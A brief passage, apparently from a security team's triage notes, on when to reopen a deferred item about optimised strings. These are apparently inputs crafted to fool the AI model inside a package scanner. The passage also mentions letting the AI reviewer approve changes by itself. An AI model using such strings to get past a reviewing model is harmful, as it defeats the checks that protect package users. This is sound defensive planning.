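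Each item left waiting needs a review date and a condition for reopening it. The team could reopen the item on optimised strings if the strings appear in a real package, if they work in a test against the scanner's own model, or if the team decides to let the AI reviewer approve changes by itself.
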